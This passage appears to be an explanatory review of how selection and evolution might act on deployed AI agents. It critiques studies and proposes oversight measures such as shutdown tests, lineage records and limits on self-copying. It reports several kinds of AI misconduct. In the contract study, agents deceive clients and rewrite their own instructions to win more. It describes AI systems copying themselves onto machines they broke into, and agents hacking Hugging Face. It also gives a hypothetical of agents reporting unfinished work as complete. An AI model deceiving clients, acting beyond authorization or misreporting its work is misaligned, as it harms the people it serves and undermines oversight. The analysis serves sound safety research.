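The assistants played three games, in which they could contribute to a public good, help prevent a disaster, or hold back from using up a shared resource. Welfare is the total payoff on a scale from the lowest possible (0%) to the highest (100%):

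| | Users with a collective instruction, groups of 4 | Users with a collective instruction, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public good | 40% | 11% | 65% | 4% |
| Preventing a disaster | 18% | 9% | 57% | 23% |
| Shared resource | 56% | 19% | 91% | 15% |

Without selection, about half the users would have had each kind of instruction. Selection therefore favoured selfish instructions everywhere except in small groups sharing a resource.

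The public-good game shows why group size matters. For each unit an assistant contributed, the group received 2 units to divide equally. The contributor got back half a unit in a group of four, but only 0.03 in a group of 64. If all four assistants in the smaller group contributed for 20 rounds, each ended up with 40 units, compared with 20 if nobody did. An assistant that contributed once and stopped when nobody else joined in lost only half a unit. This strategy can do well in small groups, where an assistant using it has a fair chance of meeting three others that do the same.

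These results bear on Cowen's question of whether many separate choices by users would add up to a tolerably cooperative system. In this study, users' choices led to much more cooperation in small groups than in large ones. No user wanted a bad outcome for everyone, but users copied what had worked well for others, which in large groups was selfishness. Willis and colleagues left out brand loyalty, the cost of switching and any communication between assistants. Real platforms could also identify and exclude cheats, which these assistants could not do.

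### Agents that rewrite their own instructions

In *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026), agents competed for contracts by describing what they could do. GPT-4o played the client and saw only these public statements. A second copy of GPT-4o, the auditor, compared the statements with each bidder's true abilities, costs and timelines. After a session, an agent reflected on what had happened and rewrote its own instructions.

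The researchers tested six models on 50 contracts. When they neither permitted nor forbade deception, the averages across the six models were:

| | Before rewriting | After rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with at least one false claim | 88% | 94% |
| Turns containing deception | 48% | 63% |
| Deceptive claims per session | 3.3 | 3.7 |
| Contracts won | 6% | 37% |

Ying and colleagues conclude that deception emerged as an evolutionarily stable strategy, meaning one that no rare alternative can displace once everyone uses it. Their experiment couldn't show this, because it had no population for an alternative to invade. Each agent rewrote its instructions only once, keeping something of the old ones, and nobody copied the winners or removed the losers. The agents changed by learning from experience, without any selection.

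The agents were already making false claims in most sessions when the experiment began, so deception didn't emerge during it either. Deceptive claims rose by only about a tenth, while the share of contracts won rose sixfold. Much of the improvement may therefore have come from the agents getting better at selling in other ways.

The researchers also steered some agents towards honesty, and one of them, using Gemini 2.5 Pro, won every contract. But the auditor counted more than five deceptive claims per session from that agent, so the comparison doesn't show how a truthful bidder would have done.

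The experiment is still useful evidence about variation. If agents under competitive pressure tend to rewrite themselves to deceive more, and companies then keep the agents that win the most contracts, selection will have plenty of deceptive variants to act on. Whether those variants spread would depend on what happens after the sale. Clients in the arena never found out whether the winner could do the job, so an agent couldn't lose its next contract because of a false promise.

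### Pressure to survive and to find mates

Pasichnyk (2026), in *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents*, put 16 agents in a small grid world where they could gather food, trade, attack one another or move. Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose every agent's actions. Each agent had to pay a fixed amount of food per turn or die, and Pasichnyk raised this amount from one run to the next:

| Food paid per turn | Trades | Attacks | Length of run in turns |
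|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (two runs) | 11 and 12 | 76 and 85 | 60 |
| 4 | 12 | 63 | 60 |
| 5 | 29 | 61 | 60 |
| 6 | 16 | 39 | 58 |
| 7 | 8 | 19 | 20 |

Pasichnyk concludes that cooperation peaks under medium pressure. But the harshest run ended after 20 turns because nearly all the agents had died. It averaged 0.4 trades per turn, which is twice the rate of the easiest runs and not far below the 0.48 of the run with the most trades. Most settings were run only once, so the difference could also be luck.

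Agents died at different rates in these runs, but none had offspring. There was no inheritance, so the population couldn't evolve.

In a further run, agents could survive more easily on the available food and could also reproduce. Eight could propose mating, and the other eight could accept or refuse. Agents never attacked one another in this run, compared with 76 attacks in one of the easy survival runs. Pasichnyk attributes the change to competition for mates, but the new run also had a smaller grid, fewer turns and new actions such as sending messages, any of which might have caused the drop in attacks.

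Mating produced three offspring, which inherited a mixture of their parents' strength, speed and other attributes, with mutations. They didn't inherit a strategy, because the same language model controlled every agent. Three births in a single run are far too few to show selection even on the inherited attributes. The experiment provides evidence about how Claude 3.5 Sonnet behaved in different circumstances, but not about how selection would change that behaviour.

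### How deployed AI differs from digital organisms

To apply the earlier experiments to AI products, we have to decide what counts as an individual that reproduces. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) treats whole trained models and their lineages as the individuals. Reproduction then includes fine-tuning a model, training one model on another's output, and training the next version. The small adjustments within a single training run count as development, like an animal's growth before birth.

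On this view, model lineages can evolve. But they do so under conditions that differ from those in Tierra and Avida:

| | Tierra and Avida | Deployed AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| What is inherited | One short program, including the code that copies it | Model weights (the numbers set by training), prompts, memories and tools, which can spread separately |
| Where variation comes from | Random errors | Mostly deliberate redesign, by people or by AI systems |
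| Who decides what is copied | Nobody in Tierra, while an experimenter's rewards influence it in Avida | Mainly companies and users |
| How many generations pass | Often thousands in one experiment | Few for whole models, possibly many for prompts |
| Whether interaction is local | Often | Often not, since software can deal with other software anywhere |
| What relatedness means | How much likelier a partner is to share a trait, usually through recent common ancestry | The same, but two copies of one model may share the trait or not, depending on where it is stored |

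Tierra's parasites saved space by dropping their ancestors' copying code. An AI agent in a data centre usually has no such code to drop, because the company's software starts new copies. The agent could still exploit other agents by using their computing time or claiming credit for their work, but Tierra is weaker evidence that it would.

Prompts and memories also make a bad trait harder to remove permanently. If a selfish instruction helps agents succeed, users can move it from an old model to a new one. But a company that finds the instruction can delete it without retraining the model.

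A larger difference is in how much variation copying introduces. Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, points out that a model that copies its own weights exactly introduces none, and so doesn't evolve. That is true of a lineage in which nothing else changes, but agents with identical weights can have different prompts, and competition between different models can still change how common each is.

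Hintze also studied very small language models that reproduced by writing out, with some errors, the instructions and data used to train their offspring. Offspring could inherit the errors, though most were fatal when nearly all the text was working code. Selection generally favours more accurate copying, and Hintze notes that a language model could reduce its error rate to zero. A lineage of self-copying AIs might therefore stop evolving unless something deliberately changed it.

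Experiments with random mutations may underestimate both how quickly a bad trait can appear among language-model agents and how quickly people can remove it. A person or an AI system can write a cheat deliberately, without waiting for the right mutation. A developer can also correct a flaw in every new copy at once, whereas selection in Avida needs many generations to remove a harmful trait.

When people decide which agents are copied, the breeder experiments are a better guide than Tierra. They predict agents that score well on whatever measure is used to choose which to copy, including in ways their breeders overlook. Tierra becomes more relevant as people hand over decisions about copying to the agents, for example by letting an agent's most productive helpers launch more helpers.

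The number of generations limits what weak selection can do. In the replicator dynamics example at the start, a type with a 10% advantage needed about 50 generations to grow from 1% to just over half of the population. That would take 25 years if companies replaced their models twice a year, but only about one year if users revised their prompts every week. We should therefore expect selection to show up in prompts and settings long before whole models, unless one model has a very large advantage.

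Strong selection changes a population faster. The arithmetic market produced large changes in 25 rounds, partly because agents that lost money soon disappeared. AI companies can also replace most of their agents in a day if a new version does better.

The lack of local interaction makes cooperation harder to sustain. On a network, the benefit of helping may have to be greater than the helper's loss multiplied by its number of neighbours, which is unlikely for an agent that deals with thousands of strangers. The results from groups of 64 assistants also suggest this. A company could recreate local interaction by making agents work in small, lasting teams. It would also have to copy successful teams whole, because if it copied individual agents, the most selfish member of each team might spread.

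Reputation could have some of the same effect without keeping agents apart. The donor game provides modest support for this, but only with one model. Agents in the real world might also change their names to escape a bad record.

### Relatedness among copies of one model

Two copies of a model share every weight, but setting relatedness (r) to 1 for them in Hamilton's rule is right only in some markets. In those markets, the rule predicts that the copies will help each other whenever the recipient gains more than the helper loses.

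Suppose three models each run a third of the agents in a market, and one model's weights give it a tendency to help. If agents meet at random, a third of the helpful agents' partners run the same model, but so do a third of everyone else's partners, so r is zero and the tendency doesn't spread. If the helpful agents instead have half of their dealings within their own company, where every agent runs their model, and the other half with random agents, two thirds of their partners are copies. Then r is 0.5, and selection favours helping if the recipient gains more than twice what the helper loses.

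The rule measures costs and benefits in copies, so it matters here only if helping affects which models people keep using. Two agents that save each other time don't spread their model if the company using them would have renewed its contract anyway.

If the tendency comes from a prompt instead, agents with identical weights can be unrelated. All 12 agents in each run of the donor game shared a model, but this didn't make GPT-4o's agents cooperate, because the competition was between their strategies. Similarly, a company that compares 100 prompts for one model and keeps the best ten is making copies of that model compete with one another.

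Whether copies of an agent will favour one another over people, as Hendrycks expects, thus depends on who interacts with whom and on what people replace when they are dissatisfied. Copies may also cooperate with one another because training made the model cooperative in general, rather than because of kin selection. In that case, they might be just as helpful to people.

### Self-copying and coordinated action

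By December 2026, AI systems had copied themselves in tests, sometimes without explicit instructions or onto machines they had broken into. Müller and colleagues find this alarming, but even they do not attribute it to evolution. A system can copy itself because training gave it general computer skills and it found copying useful for a task.

Unauthorised action is also weak evidence that selection favours selfish traits. For example, the hacking of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents doesn't show that such agents had left more copies than obedient ones. Agents with the same weights, in the same situation, will often do the same thing, and they may also imitate one another or agree on a plan. If they all behave alike, selection has no differences to act on, however harmful the behaviour is.

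A growing number of incidents can also be misleading. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) distinguishes the rate of harmful behaviour from the total amount, because systems with more opportunities to fail will fail more often. If 1,000 agents cause two incidents a month and 10,000 agents cause 20, individual agents haven't become more dangerous.

Selection can also go unnoticed when every agent obeys its instructions. A company that drops one assistant and buys 1,000 copies of another is selecting between them, and so are users who keep the assistant that flatters them.

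### Thresholds and signs of selection

Since incidents are a poor guide, Rana and Singh want regulators to look for the conditions that make evolution possible. Their "evolvability risk assessment" would examine five properties of an AI system:

- whether it can start new copies by itself
- whether prompts, memories, tools, code or other changes persist from one version to the next
- whether it can produce variation, for example by rewriting its own code or combining models
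- whether rewards, benchmarks, market success or the ability to avoid detection affect which versions survive
- whether it has access to browsers, cloud computers, robots or the workings of an institution

An ordinary customer-service agent might have four of these properties: a saved memory, a prompt that another model rewrites each month, a manager who keeps the version with the happiest customers, and access to a web browser. It would lack only the ability to start copies by itself. Regulators would need more than the list to decide whether that difference is enough to exempt it.

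Rana and Singh propose more specific conditions for releasing high-impact agents. No agent could obtain cloud computing or deploy itself without supervision. Each variant would carry a digital signature that its developer could revoke, so other systems could refuse to run it. Agents would run in isolated environments, with independent records of their riskiest actions, and would have to pass shutdown tests in unfamiliar conditions.

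An inspector could check most of these conditions, but they aren't yet measurements because Rana and Singh give no numbers. A regulator might also limit how many generations of copies can be made without a person's approval. The limit could be zero for agents with access to the open internet and higher for those in a sealed test environment.

Rana and Singh would also require developers to keep lineage records of prompts, memories, tools, model combinations and other inherited parts. These records could help trace a faulty agent and would let researchers measure selection directly.

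Suppose a platform runs 10,000 agents, and 200 of them have a habit of reporting unfinished work as complete. Six months later, 1,000 out of 10,000 have the habit. Of these, 300 descend from agents that already had it, and the other 700 acquired it through a software update. If the original 200 passed the habit on to all their descendants, selection accounts for 1 percentage point of the increase from 2% to 10%, and the update accounts for 7. The totals alone could look like strong selection, but stricter rules on copying agents would have prevented little of the increase.

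Even that one point might be an accident. Agents with the habit may have been copied more because they worked for companies that happened to be expanding, not because of how they reported their work. The evidence for selection would be stronger if the habit spread faster than other habits on many separate platforms and stopped spreading where customers began to check the work.

*Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* recommends tracking the share of agents that exceed a risk threshold, the diversity of their strategies and the spread of unsafe behaviour. A fall in diversity could be evidence of selection if the surviving agents shared a recent ancestor, as they did in most runs of the market that charged for tokens. If they had different ancestors but had all received the same update, the fall would be evidence of redesign.

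A platform could also run the neutral comparison itself. It would choose the parents of a small, random share of its new agents by lottery instead of by profit or user ratings, and otherwise treat those agents the same as the rest. If reporting unfinished work as complete became more common only among the other agents, the platform would know that its selection method was spreading the habit.
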